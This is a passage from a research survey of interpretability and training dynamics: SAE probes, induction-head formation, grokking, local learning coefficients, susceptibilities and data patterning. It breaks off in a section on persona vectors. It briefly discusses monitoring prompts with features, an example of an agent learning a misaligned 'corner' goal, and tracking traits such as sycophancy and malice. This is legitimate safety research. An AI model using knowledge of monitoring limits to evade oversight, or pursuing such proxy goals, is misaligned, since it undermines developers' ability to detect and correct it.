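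Sam Marks, who co-developed SHIFT, objected in an online exchange that the experiment doesn't show how well an SAE decomposes activations. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not give sparse probes an advantage, and that a fairer test would have people use their understanding to choose which features to keep, as SHIFT does. He also acknowledged that deleting gendered words had since worked well on SHIFT's task, so the task was easier than he had thought. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a gap this large means the SAE has failed to find a useful concept, whatever the reason.

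Marks is right that the result is weak evidence about SAEs as descriptions of a model, but it is stronger evidence against relying on a few of their features to monitor new prompts. However, the probes predicted the label people had given a prompt, and a harmful request kept its label whether or not Gemma refused it, so even a perfect probe of this kind might not show whether the model will comply. One commenter suggested predicting refusal from part of the prompt instead, which would have tested whether a probe could predict the model's future behaviour. The team reduced its work on SAEs after these and other results. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that by December 2025 the team had moved away from complete reverse-engineering towards work it could test on current models.

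### Predictions that have worked, by model size

Guarantees about behaviour on untested inputs exist only for models with thousands of weights. In models of about 100,000 to 19 million parameters, signs that a model had learned a general rule have predicted its behaviour, but on tasks that researchers had designed around two known rules. In GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters, researchers could correctly predict from the indirect-object circuit that repeating both names would cause more errors. At 9 billion parameters, the successful method was a linear probe, which recognised a property of the prompt but did not explain how the model would use it.

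Li and colleagues cite two other studies in which causal analysis did help with unfamiliar inputs. Gurnee and colleagues inspected attention patterns on a counting task, hypothesised a particular failure from them, and then produced it with a kind of visual illusion. Huang and colleagues found that features with a causal role predicted errors on unfamiliar inputs better than other features did. Both studies are more relevant to control than studies using probes, because researchers can also change the part that predicts the error.

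At the largest scale, the most reliable predictions don't use a model's parts. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, say that AI researchers rarely predict a model's properties before training it, but that pretraining loss is an exception. Developers can forecast it reasonably well from model size and computing budget by extending a curve fitted to smaller models. They use these forecasts to plan training runs and to notice when one goes wrong. The curve doesn't explain why the loss falls, and two models with the same loss can still follow different rules on unfamiliar inputs.

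## How do the parts form during training?

A forecast of the average loss doesn't show when a model will acquire a particular ability, because the average covers so many abilities that a jump in one rarely changes it noticeably. A well-studied exception is the ability to continue a repeated sequence such as A B C A B, which depends on a circuit of two attention heads. The loss curve visibly changes when this circuit forms.

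### An abrupt change early in training

In this circuit, a previous-token head passes information about the first B on to C, and an induction head uses that information to find C. The same two steps work whatever A, B and C are, so the circuit can continue sequences that never occurred in the training data. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues identified induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens. To count as an induction head, a head has to attend to the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared, and raise that following token's logit.

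"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers over the course of training and measured in-context learning, which is the use of earlier text to predict later text. The score was the fall in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage. In models with more than one layer, the score rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A score of 0.4 means that the right token is typically e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as probable at the 500th position as at the 50th, compared with 1.16 times for a score of 0.15.

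Induction heads appeared in the same window of training as in-context learning, perhaps the first 1–2% for large models, and the loss curve had a small bump there. One-layer models can't form induction heads, which need the output of a head in an earlier layer, and they never acquired much in-context learning.

Individual predictions also changed as expected. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at completing "Dursley" where the name had already occurred. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

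Olsson and colleagues considered another explanation for this timing. The models may have been learning more generally to use one layer's output in another, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that improve in-context learning. The timing is also less precise in the large models, for which they had only about 15 checkpoints.

### Removing the heads and changing when they form

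Ablating a finished model's induction heads tests whether the model uses them. Olsson and colleagues found that almost all the in-context learning in small models without MLPs came from these heads, but they did not run ablations on their largest models.

However, ablation can't establish how the ability arose. Ablating induction heads at the end of training would give the same result whether the model had always used them for this ability or had first learned to use its context in some other way.

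To test the role of formation, the researchers made the circuit easier to form. They changed the key that each head compares with its query at position *j* to

k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁,

where training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. In A B C A B, the key at C then contains part of the key of the B before it, so one head can find C without help from an earlier layer. With these "smeared keys", one-layer models developed the in-context learning they otherwise lacked. In deeper models the jump came earlier.

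Barez and colleagues argue that this result, unlike ablation, supports the claim that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop. The researchers changed when the circuit could form, and the timing of the ability changed with it. Olsson and colleagues nonetheless call ablation by far their strongest evidence, and rate the smeared-key test as medium evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones. They mainly wanted to know how much of a model's in-context learning comes from induction heads, which ablation measures more directly. Smeared keys also help any other computation that has to find a token by what came before it, so the test doesn't completely isolate induction.

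The training data and the context length also affect when the circuit forms. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the circuit forms more slowly when the context is longer. The data matter because an induction head is useful only if things recur within the same passage. Barez and colleagues describe experiments with artificial data in which in-context learning emerged only when the data had many rare classes and items came in clusters. When the data were uniform, the model stored the answers in its weights instead.

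### Gradual changes that add up to a jump

It is not obvious how training can build a circuit of two heads when neither is likely to reduce the loss alone. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh et al., 2024) studies this in transformers trained on a small task. Each prompt contains examples with randomly chosen labels, then a new item from the same class as one of them, and the model has to copy that example's label.

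A method called clamping fixes chosen activations throughout training. A researcher could, for instance, supply a perfect previous-token head from the first step and see how quickly the rest of the circuit develops. If the abrupt change then comes much earlier, the time needed to form that head had been delaying it. Ablation after training can't reveal this, because by then every part has already formed.

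*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) reports that the experiments separated the circuit into three sub-circuits. Barez and colleagues emphasise instead that many heads gradually develop induction-like behaviour and that their contributions largely add up. These descriptions are compatible because the effects of heads that do the same job add together, whereas the steps within one circuit depend on each other, so their effects multiply.

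Gradual progress can look like a jump when the steps of a circuit multiply together. As an invented example, suppose a circuit has three steps, and its effect is the product of how well each one works. If all three work at 0.3, the effect is 0.3³, or about 0.03. At 0.6 it is 0.22, and at 0.9 it is 0.73. Each step improves by 0.3 both times, but the second improvement adds almost three times as much to the effect.

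Someone who looks for a component that suddenly switched on may therefore find none. But gradual changes inside the model could help researchers predict an abrupt change in its behaviour.

### Grokking and the clock algorithm

The clearest case of such a warning comes from small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers train a network on some pairs of numbers and test it on the rest. The network soon gets nearly all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the test pairs stays near chance for a long time and then rises sharply. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

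Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out what the finished network does. It represents each number as a position on a circle, using the values cos(wa) and sin(wa) for the number *a*. It combines two numbers with identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

Each possible answer *c* then gets a logit that depends on cos(w(a + b − c)). The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, and adding a full turn to the angle doesn't change its value.

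On the 12-hour clock, the simplest choice of *w* is 30 degrees. The right answer then scores 1, but the numbers on either side of it score almost as much (cos 30°, or 0.87). If the network adds a second cosine with *w* equal to 150 degrees, the right answer scores 2, its neighbours score 0.87 − 0.87 = 0, and no wrong answer scores more than 1. Using several frequencies therefore makes the right answer stand out.

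Researchers who know the algorithm can define a progress measure, a number calculated from the network's internals that changes continuously as the mechanism forms. For example, they can keep only the parts of the computation that use the final network's frequencies and test how well those parts predict the answers. When researchers applied such measures to earlier checkpoints, they found that the circuit had grown gradually during the long plateau. Test accuracy jumped only once this circuit dominated and training had removed the memorised answers.

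Progress measures don't explain why the network stops relying on memorisation when it already gets the training pairs right. Varma and colleagues (2023) attributed this to weight decay, which favours the circuit with smaller weights when two fit the training pairs equally well. Memorising requires larger weights as the number of pairs grows, but the clock algorithm doesn't.

Suppose that memorising costs 1 unit per pair and the algorithm costs 500 (again invented). The algorithm is cheaper with more than 500 training pairs, and memorising is cheaper with fewer. This account makes two predictions:

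- If developers continue to train a network that has grokked, but on fewer than 500 pairs, it should return to memorising and lose its accuracy on the test pairs. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking.
- Near 500 pairs, neither circuit has a clear advantage, so the network may settle at an intermediate test accuracy. They called this semi-grokking.

Experiments confirmed both predictions. This is much stronger evidence than fitting an explanation to a known curve, because the researchers derived new phenomena from the competition between two circuits and then observed them. But grokking occurs almost exclusively on small closed tasks. Barez and colleagues point out that pretraining a language model differs from these tasks in dataset size, weight decay and the number of passes over the data, and that nobody has shown that the quantitative results transfer.

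### Delaying grammar

Chen and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment closer to ordinary language, in which they trained models to fill in masked words. During a sharp drop in the loss, attention heads quite suddenly began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. Accuracy on a grammar test improved only afterwards.

The order alone doesn't prove that the attention pattern was needed for grammar, since something else could have produced both in that order. Chen and colleagues therefore suppressed the pattern during training, which delayed the grammatical ability. Biderman and colleagues take this as confirmation that the pattern caused the ability. The experiment is a good complement to the one with smeared keys, which made an ability appear earlier. But suppression could also have disturbed other things the same heads were learning, so the delay doesn't prove that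 only the grammatical links mattered.

Factual recall may develop in a similar order. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which a model's factual knowledge stopped improving while attention circuits for recalling facts formed, then improved rapidly.

### The same ability with different heads

A circuit that forms early can change later in training. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, three language models with about a billion active parameters each. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights on each token. Xu gave checkpoints of each model sequences of random tokens in which the pair A B occurs once and A occurs again later. A head counted as an induction head if its attention to B was at least 50 times a uniform baseline.

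The core of the final circuit appeared within the first 0.3–2% of training, depending on the model. In OLMo, two of the three final induction heads passed the threshold by 10 billion tokens, out of about 3 trillion. In Pythia, induction heads appeared between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, which is consistent with the window Olsson and colleagues found. OLMoE already had them at its first published checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, so the checkpoints don't show when they formed.

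But after the circuits formed, some heads dropped out and others joined. Xu measured the overlap as the number of heads in both the first and the final circuit, divided by the number in either. It was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. The final circuits have only three or four heads, so small changes lower the overlap a lot. A circuit that begins with one head and gains two more has an overlap of a third, even though it lost none. OLMo's low overlap comes entirely from heads that joined late, but in Pythia and OLMoE strong heads lost their role. OLMoE's two strongest induction heads at formation attended to the right token about 165 and 156 times as much as the baseline, and by the end these figures had fallen to 3 and 1.

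Heads that lost the attention pattern didn't always lose their function. Xu ablated these heads when they formed and at the end of training, and measured the change in accuracy on the repeated sequences.

| Heads ablated | Effect at formation | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, all heads that lost the pattern | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| OLMoE, all heads that lost the pattern | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE, one that became an attention sink | | −0.3 |
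| OLMoE, one that became a duplicate-token head | | −3.1 |
| OLMoE, one that was always a duplicate-token head | | −3.2 |

An attention sink is a head that attends mostly to the first token, whatever the text. Heads that became sinks, as all of Pythia's did, stopped contributing to induction. A duplicate-token head attends to the earlier occurrence of the current token, which helps the model find the token that followed it. These heads remained important, although a search for the induction pattern would have missed them.

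The effects at the end of training look small because the models by then got only about 4–5% of these artificial sequences right. A 3-point drop therefore removes most of their accuracy, but random ablations can also change such a low score noticeably, so Xu compared each result with several random ablations. Xu had one training run per model, and OLMoE was the only model where Xu found heads that turned into duplicate-token heads, so how common that change is remains unclear.

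An early checkpoint can help a developer find a circuit, but it is a poor basis for choosing which heads to ablate later. In Pythia, a list of heads drawn from an early checkpoint would include some that had since become sinks and omit a strong one that joined the circuit later.

Studies of other circuits reached similar conclusions. Biderman and colleagues cite Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found that the general mechanism stayed the same across checkpoints and model sizes, while the neurons involved changed considerably. Mechanisms can also change. Some induction heads turn into heads that represent the task a prompt is demonstrating, and models come to rely mainly on these heads when learning from a few examples. In some artificial settings, in-context learning appears and then disappears while the loss is still falling, because the model has stored the answers in its weights.

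### Following features between checkpoints

Features are harder to follow than heads, because a head keeps its place in the network while a feature's direction can move. Suppose a model stores feature 1 along (1, 0) and feature 2 along (0, 1). Further training rotates all the activations by 90 degrees, and the later layers adjust to match. The model behaves exactly as before, but feature 1 now lies along (0, 1) and feature 2 along (−1, 0). A probe for feature 1 from the old checkpoint would now read feature 2 with the sign reversed, and steering along feature 1's old direction would suppress feature 2.

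Real changes between checkpoints are less tidy, but probes and SAEs trained on one checkpoint do work less well on another. To follow a feature, researchers must first work out which direction in the new checkpoint corresponds to the old one. According to Barez and colleagues, studies that solve this problem in different ways find broadly the same order of development. Features for particular tokens and other surface properties form first, followed by abstract features and features shared between languages. A single feature typically begins as noisy activity and becomes coherent. Its direction keeps drifting after its meaning has settled, then stabilises.

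A steering vector can therefore stop working after further training even if the model still represents the concept. Biderman and colleagues note that SAEs trained from different random starts can also learn different features. If a feature seems to vanish between checkpoints, a researcher has to check whether the model changed or only the SAE did.

Knowing how a part formed can also change how important it seems. Researchers once thought class-selective neurons were promising for interpretability because each is active mainly for one of a classifier's output classes. Later work found that these neurons made the classifier perform worse, and Ranadive and colleagues (2023) explained this by showing that they were left over from early training. Someone who saw only the finished network could easily have mistaken them for its main mechanism, since they were the easiest neurons to label.

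### Is the jump in the model or in the score?

Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that this is often an artefact of the metric. Exact-match scoring, for example, gives no credit unless the whole answer is right. If a model has to produce ten digits and its errors are independent, improving steadily from 70% to 80%, 90% and 99% accuracy per digit raises its exact-match score from 3% to 11%, 35% and 90%.

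This arithmetic resembles that of the three-step circuit, except that the circuit's multiplication happens inside the model. Using a continuous metric removes a jump caused by the scoring, but not one caused by interacting parts. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as a difference between two losses, so an all-or-nothing score can't explain its rise.

Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, since sharp changes also occur in continuous metrics, in the losses on individual examples and inside models. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) also cites tests in which jumps persisted under continuous metrics.

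Conversely, a smooth loss curve is no evidence that every ability develops smoothly, because an average can hide real jumps. If a model learns a thousand skills abruptly but at different times, its total loss may fall almost smoothly. By grouping examples whose losses fall together during training, researchers found concepts that models had learned abruptly while the overall curve showed nothing unusual.

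Behaviour and mechanism can change at different speeds. In grokking, accuracy jumps while the circuit grows gradually. It is still unclear which abrupt changes in behaviour reflect a real change in mechanism, and a developer can't tell from the shape of a benchmark curve.

### Forecasts from internals and from behaviour

If parts form before the behaviour they support, developers might be able to predict a new ability by monitoring them. But nearly all the evidence for this is retrospective, as Barez and colleagues stress. Researchers take a finished model, work out the mechanism and then look for signs of it in earlier checkpoints. The progress measures for grokking, for example, came from analysing the trained network. The evidence from the local learning coefficient, a measure of the shape of the loss around a model's weights, is also retrospective so far.

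One of Xu's measurements estimates how many directions a head's output uses across many inputs. For Pythia's strongest induction head, this number rose from 2.6 to 27 between about 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, but the head's attention to the right token didn't pass the threshold until around 6.3 billion tokens. In all ten final induction heads that Xu sampled, the number had risen by the time the head passed the threshold.

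A developer watching this measure during training would get an early warning that a head was specialising, but would not learn in what. Xu chose the ten heads because they had become induction heads, but attention sinks also had high values. Ranking the heads by this measure over the whole of training put many sinks ahead of the induction heads.

Behavioural forecasts have done better on this point. Snell and colleagues (2024) built on the finding that fine-tuning on a task makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. They fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, measured how far this shifted the point at which the ability appeared, and fitted a curve they called an emergence law. They used the curve to estimate when the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

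Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 fine-tuning examples bring out an ability in models with a pretraining loss of 2.6. With 1,000 examples the loss has to be 2.4, and with 100 it has to be 2.2. Extending the trend to almost no examples gives a rough estimate of the loss at which the ability appears without fine-tuning. Developers can forecast a larger model's loss before training it, so they can estimate whether it will reach that threshold. Kendiukhov reports evidence that pretraining loss predicts such abilities better than parameter count does, which makes it a sensible scale for these forecasts.

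Using only small models, Snell and colleagues could predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. This is a modest extrapolation, but the larger models were not used to fit the prediction. The method required no knowledge of circuits or features. The researchers did need to know which ability to look for and have examples of it, so the method can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

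The course of a training run can also help forecast memorisation. In earlier work, Biderman and others found that partly trained checkpoints of a model were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting which texts the final model would memorise, although they judged their method insufficient. This evidence, too, came from behaviour. To test internal precursors fairly, researchers would need to choose the measure and the threshold in advance, apply them to a new training run, and compare the result with a forecast made from loss and benchmark scores.

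## Can loss-landscape theory connect training data to internal structure?

Researchers could define the progress measures for grokking only because they had already worked out the finished mechanism. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in general, offers a measurement that doesn't require knowing the mechanism. It concerns the loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of all the weights, much as altitude is a function of position on a map. The shape of this landscape around a trained model depends on the training data and perhaps on the mechanisms inside the model. If it depends on both, developers might be able to work backwards from a mechanism they want to the data that would produce it.

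### Measuring how much room a solution has

A tiny network that multiplies its input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b* computes the same function with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 as with *a* = 1 and *b* = 6. Roughly speaking, a model is singular if its weights can vary in many ways without changing the function it computes, and neural networks are extremely singular. The number of weights is therefore a poor measure of their complexity.

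The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures it by volume. Take a minimum of the loss and consider all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks, so does the volume V of this region, and close to the minimum

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

where c is a constant (in some cases there is also a logarithmic factor). With a single weight, the volume is just a length. If the loss is w², it stays below ε as long as w is between −√ε and √ε, so the length is 2√ε and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4.

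| Loss | Length where loss is below 0.01 | Length where loss is below 0.0001 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.20 | 1/4 |

The flatter minimum has the lower coefficient because the range of w with loss below ε shrinks more slowly as ε falls. Multiplying the loss by a constant makes it steeper but doesn't change the coefficient. For a loss of 100w², the range is a tenth as long as for w² at every ε, but its length is still proportional to √ε, so λ is still 1/2.

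With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², λ is 1. If the second weight has no effect, the loss is w₁² and λ falls to 1/2. An ordinary bowl in *d* dimensions has a λ of *d*/2, while a singular model can have a much lower one. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance ε is halved.

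### Why simpler solutions can win

The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which spreads probability over all possible weights and shifts it towards those that fit the data. Watanabe's formula gives each solution a score called the free energy, and most of the probability goes to the solution with the lowest:

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the solution's average loss. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower λ is more probable. With 1,000 examples and λ values of 10 and 12, the odds in its favour are 1,000², or a million to one, ignoring the smaller terms.

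If the losses differ, the favoured solution can change as data accumulate. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A, but a coefficient 5 higher. With 2,000 examples, B's advantage from better fit is 20 and its extra complexity penalty is 38, so A is favoured. With 10,000 examples, the advantage is 100 and the penalty is 46, so B is favoured. The switch comes at about 4,200 examples and is sudden because the probabilities depend exponentially on these terms. This makes it a possible model for abrupt transitions in training.

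But developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows one path through the landscape instead of taking all possible weight settings into account at once. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) cites some theoretical and empirical support for treating the two processes alike, but calls the correspondence a hypothesis.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead start at the trained weights w\* and let a sampler wander nearby. Each step moves the weights towards lower loss on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards w\* with strength γ, and adds random noise. The estimate is

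λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the visited weights − loss at w\*),

where β sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss. In a flat region the sampler can wander without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low. For a loss of w², with no pull, the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ), which gives the correct answer of 1/2.

The pull distorts the estimate. For a loss of *a*w², an ideal sampler would give nβ*a*/(2nβ*a* + γ). Wang and Murfet used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 for a language model. At those settings, the estimate is 0.08 for w² and 0.48 for 100w², although both have a true coefficient of 1/2. The estimate therefore partly depends on steepness, which doesn't affect the true coefficient.

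Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on networks without nonlinear functions, for which the true coefficients are known, and found it accurate up to 100 million parameters. For other networks the true values are usually unknown, and the researchers recommend comparing estimates only between similar models. In an image classifier, for instance, higher learning rates and smaller batches gave lower estimates and better test accuracy.

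The sampler also needs tuning. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) had to adjust the sampler's settings to keep the estimates numerically stable, and used a step size six times larger in one experiment than in another. An apparent difference between two models may therefore come from the settings.

### Stages of training

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. They placed stage boundaries where the estimates levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

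| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It began to use position and learned common short sequences |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

In the second stage, heads that would later form the induction circuit began to work together, before the model's outputs or attention patterns measurably changed.

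A second model, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to infer a linear relationship from examples in its prompt. Its training also had five stages. In the third and fourth, the model's estimated LLC fell, and the model became worse at handling unusually large inputs while still improving on typical ones. A developer watching only the ordinary loss would have missed this decline.

The word "Drives" in the title overstates the evidence. The stages coincided with changes in the models, but Hoogland and colleagues leave establishing a causal link to future work. They also looked for changes after drawing the stage boundaries, which makes a match easier to find, although other training runs divided in similar ways. The theory also doesn't fully explain the stages in which the LLC fell, because in its standard example of a transition, complexity rises as loss falls.

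### Coefficients for single heads

One number for a whole model can't show which part is changing, so *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) introduced refined coefficients. Researchers compute one for a single attention head by letting only that head's weights vary. They can also measure the loss on a chosen kind of data, such as computer code.

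In two-layer models of the same design, the heads' coefficients started out similar and then separated by type. Heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction heads and bracket-matching heads, ended with low coefficients. Heads that had memorised many multigrams, the paper's term for particular sequences with or without gaps, ended with high coefficients. This makes sense because each memorised sequence adds a constraint on the weights. The paper also reported a multigram circuit.

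### Susceptibilities

A refined coefficient shows how tightly the data constrain a head, but not which texts constrain it. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measure this with susceptibilities, a term from physics. A magnetic susceptibility is the rate at which a material's magnetisation changes with an applied magnetic field. In a neural network, a small change in the training data takes the place of the field.

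Suppose we mix a little legal text into the data, so that the new distribution is (1 − h) times the old one plus h times legal text. The susceptibility of a head is the rate at which its average excess loss φ changes as h rises from zero. φ is the quantity in the LLC estimate, measured with only that head's weights varying. Nobody has to retrain the model, because the derivative equals a covariance that the sampler can estimate around the existing weights. For a single token it is

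χ = −Cov(φ, loss on this token − average loss).

As an invented example, suppose the sampler visits two settings of a head's weights. In the first, φ is 0.02 and the token's loss is 1.0 above average. In the second, φ is 0.06 and the token's loss is 1.4 above average. The covariance is 0.052 − 0.04 × 1.2 = 0.004, so χ is −0.004. Changes to the head that hurt the model overall also hurt its prediction of this token, which suggests that the head helps to predict it. A positive value suggests that the head works against the token. (In practice, researchers judge the sign only after subtracting the head's average over many tokens.)

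Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for all 16 heads of the 3-million-parameter model, then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of variation. The first pattern was nearly the same in every head and related to where words begin and end. It accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The second pattern accounted for less than 2% in either layer, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others in four separately trained models.

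Earlier work had identified these heads by other means, so the result is a test of the method and not a discovery. It is a good test because nothing in the calculation specified which heads belonged together. The second pattern contrasts repeated sequences with word endings, and the induction circuit with the rest of the model, so it isn't purely about induction.

### Turning the measurement around

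Wang and Murfet use the same numbers to choose training data. They put the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with a row for each internal measurement and a column for each piece of data. If dh is a small change in the weight given to each piece of data, the measurements change by

dμ = χ dh.

To bring about a wanted change dμ, they solve for the data:

dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest data change that works. They call this patterning and describe it as the dual of interpretability.

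Suppose one unit of extra weight on one type of text raises measurement A by 2 and doesn't change B, while one unit on another type raises both by 1. To raise B by 1 without changing A, a developer could add one unit of weight to the second type and remove half a unit from the first, which cancels the increase in A. If every type of text changed A and B equally, no reweighting could change one without the other.

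**Strengthening or blocking a circuit.** In their first experiment, Wang and Murfet scored the 3-million-parameter model's training tokens by the second pattern, then retrained the model. They multiplied the loss on tokens that scored strongly on the induction side by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting.

With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed at all. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and attended more strongly to the right token. Models with normal weights typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

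The side effects were visible but moderate. Among the compared runs, loss on the original data was lowest with normal weights and highest with a weight of 0, as expected if repeated sequences are common in text. Blocking the circuit also changed how the model responded to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

This experiment lacks a comparison with a simpler method. The tokens that mattered most were repeated sequences, which a short program can find without using susceptibilities. Two of Wang and Murfet's own checks, which used edits chosen by hand, suggest that simple changes to the training text can have large effects. When they shortened long runs of spaces, the part of the model's susceptibility map that sorted spaces by run length lost its structure, and when they added long runs of closing curly brackets, a similar structure developed for brackets.

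**Choosing between two rules.** The second experiment is harder to replace with a simple filter. It uses Li and colleagues' bracket task, in which a model can fit all the training data either by counting brackets or by checking their nesting. The aim was to make training end more often at one rule's solution by raising the LLC of the other rule's solution relative to it.

Wang and Murfet took the three models that best followed each rule and measured susceptibilities on 1,024 training strings. The strings that most raised the coefficient of the nesting solution were those that would be correctly nested without two extra closing brackets at the end, such as "(())))". For the counting solution, they chose strings such as ")(()))", where the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two and the running count has too many closing brackets for much of the string. They generated thousands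 of strings of each kind and replaced some of the invalid strings in the training data with copies of them. Both rules reject all the new strings, so the labels favour neither rule.

They then trained 100 models on each dataset and tested them on strings that only the nesting rule classifies correctly.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the test strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More strings that are almost nested | 0.004 |
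| More strings with almost equal counts | 0.497 |

After the first change, all 100 models learned to count. The second moved the average in the intended direction but left it near one half, so a developer who trained a single model could not rely on getting the nesting rule. Wang and Murfet attribute the weaker effect to a difference in rarity, since almost-nested strings are about seven times rarer than the other kind in random data and adding them therefore changes the data more.

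The second change also worked for the wrong reason. It was predicted to raise the coefficient of the counting solution. Instead the coefficients of all the models fell, and those of the nesting models fell furthest. Wang and Murfet suggest that their equation, which holds for tiny changes in the data, did not hold for large ones.

This is still one of the clearer cases of a measurement on trained models guiding a change to training. However, Wang and Murfet picked the six models by their accuracy on the test strings, so they already had examples on which the rules disagree. A developer with such examples could probably just add them to the training data, correctly labelled, instead of using this method. People also had to recognise what the selected strings had in common. On the counting side, the most extreme strings were valid ones with no obvious pattern, and the team used the invalid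 ones because they were easier to describe.

### Hindsight, cost and scale

Hoogland and colleagues found their stage boundaries by smoothing the curve of a finished run. During training, a brief levelling-off could be a boundary or noise. Patterning also depends on hindsight, since the induction experiment took its susceptibilities from a trained model and applied them to new runs. Proponents can reply that the LLC at least detects changes nobody had thought to look for, though someone still has to interpret them afterwards. Wang and Murfet plan to adjust the data during training, as structure emerges, but have not yet done so.

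The computation required is a more immediate obstacle. Wang and Murfet measure it in forward passes, each of which runs the model once on a sample. Training the small language model took about 15 million passes. Mapping the susceptibilities of one checkpoint took 40 million, and the induction experiment took 7.7 billion, about 500 times as many as training.

Wang and Murfet reply that measurement takes less compute relative to training as models grow. The compute needed to measure one checkpoint grows in proportion to the model's size, while the compute needed to train the model on the best amount of data grows with the square of its size. A model ten times larger would need ten times as much compute to measure and a hundred times as much to train. This argument holds for a fixed sample of text. But the induction experiment scored a large share of the training data, and larger models train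 on more data, so the compute needed for measurement would grow much faster. For such experiments, they propose training a second model to predict the susceptibilities, or intervening only during short critical periods.

The measurements already work on larger models. Baker and colleagues report spending about $2,000 to measure every attention head in one checkpoint of Pythia 410M, and about $5,000 for Pythia 1.4B. They also cite LLC estimates for models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used susceptibilities to sort tokens into 510 interpretable clusters in Pythia-14M, about half of which matched SAE features. The clusters stayed coherent when measured in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. This is decent evidence that susceptibilities detect real structure beyond the smallest models, but *Towards Spectroscopy* left changing the data to future work. Baker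 and colleagues expect larger models to need more sophisticated analysis than principal components, and consider it an open question whether such analysis will reveal the more complex structures in those models.

Researchers at Timaeus, an organisation that works on this theory, and their collaborators produced most of these results, many of them using the same small model design. Wang and Murfet hope to eventually use patterning on misaligned goals. In their example, an agent is rewarded for reaching cheese that is usually in a corner, and it may learn to go to the corner because that policy is simpler, even though it earns less reward. A developer would look for training examples that raise the complexity of the corner policy relative to the cheese policy. She would first need a way to recognise each policy inside the agent, and nobody has yet tried this.

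## Can developers use internal parts to steer training?

Patterning is aimed at designing, the hardest of three abilities that Biderman and colleagues propose as measures of progress in understanding training. The easiest is predicting, which means forecasting a property of a model before the training run ends and ideally before it begins. Intervening means noticing that a run is heading for an undesirable result and changing it in time. Designing means choosing the desired properties in advance and building a training procedure that reliably produces them. Biderman and colleagues regard these abilities as necessary signs of understanding, but not proof of it. Someone could forecast a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good procedure by trying enough settings, without knowing why either works.

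A developer doesn't need the explanation if the method works. Looking inside the model is worthwhile for her if it gives earlier warnings or better corrections than she could get from the training data and the model's outputs.

### Persona vectors

Fine-tuning can change a model's character as well as its skills. Chen and colleagues (2025) track these changes with persona vectors, which are difference-in-means directions for traits such as sycophancy, malice or a tendency to make things up. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), extracting these vectors is automatic and requires only a written description of the trait.

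If v is a trait's vector, scaled to length one, a model's movement along it during fine-tuning is

(average h after − average h before) · v.

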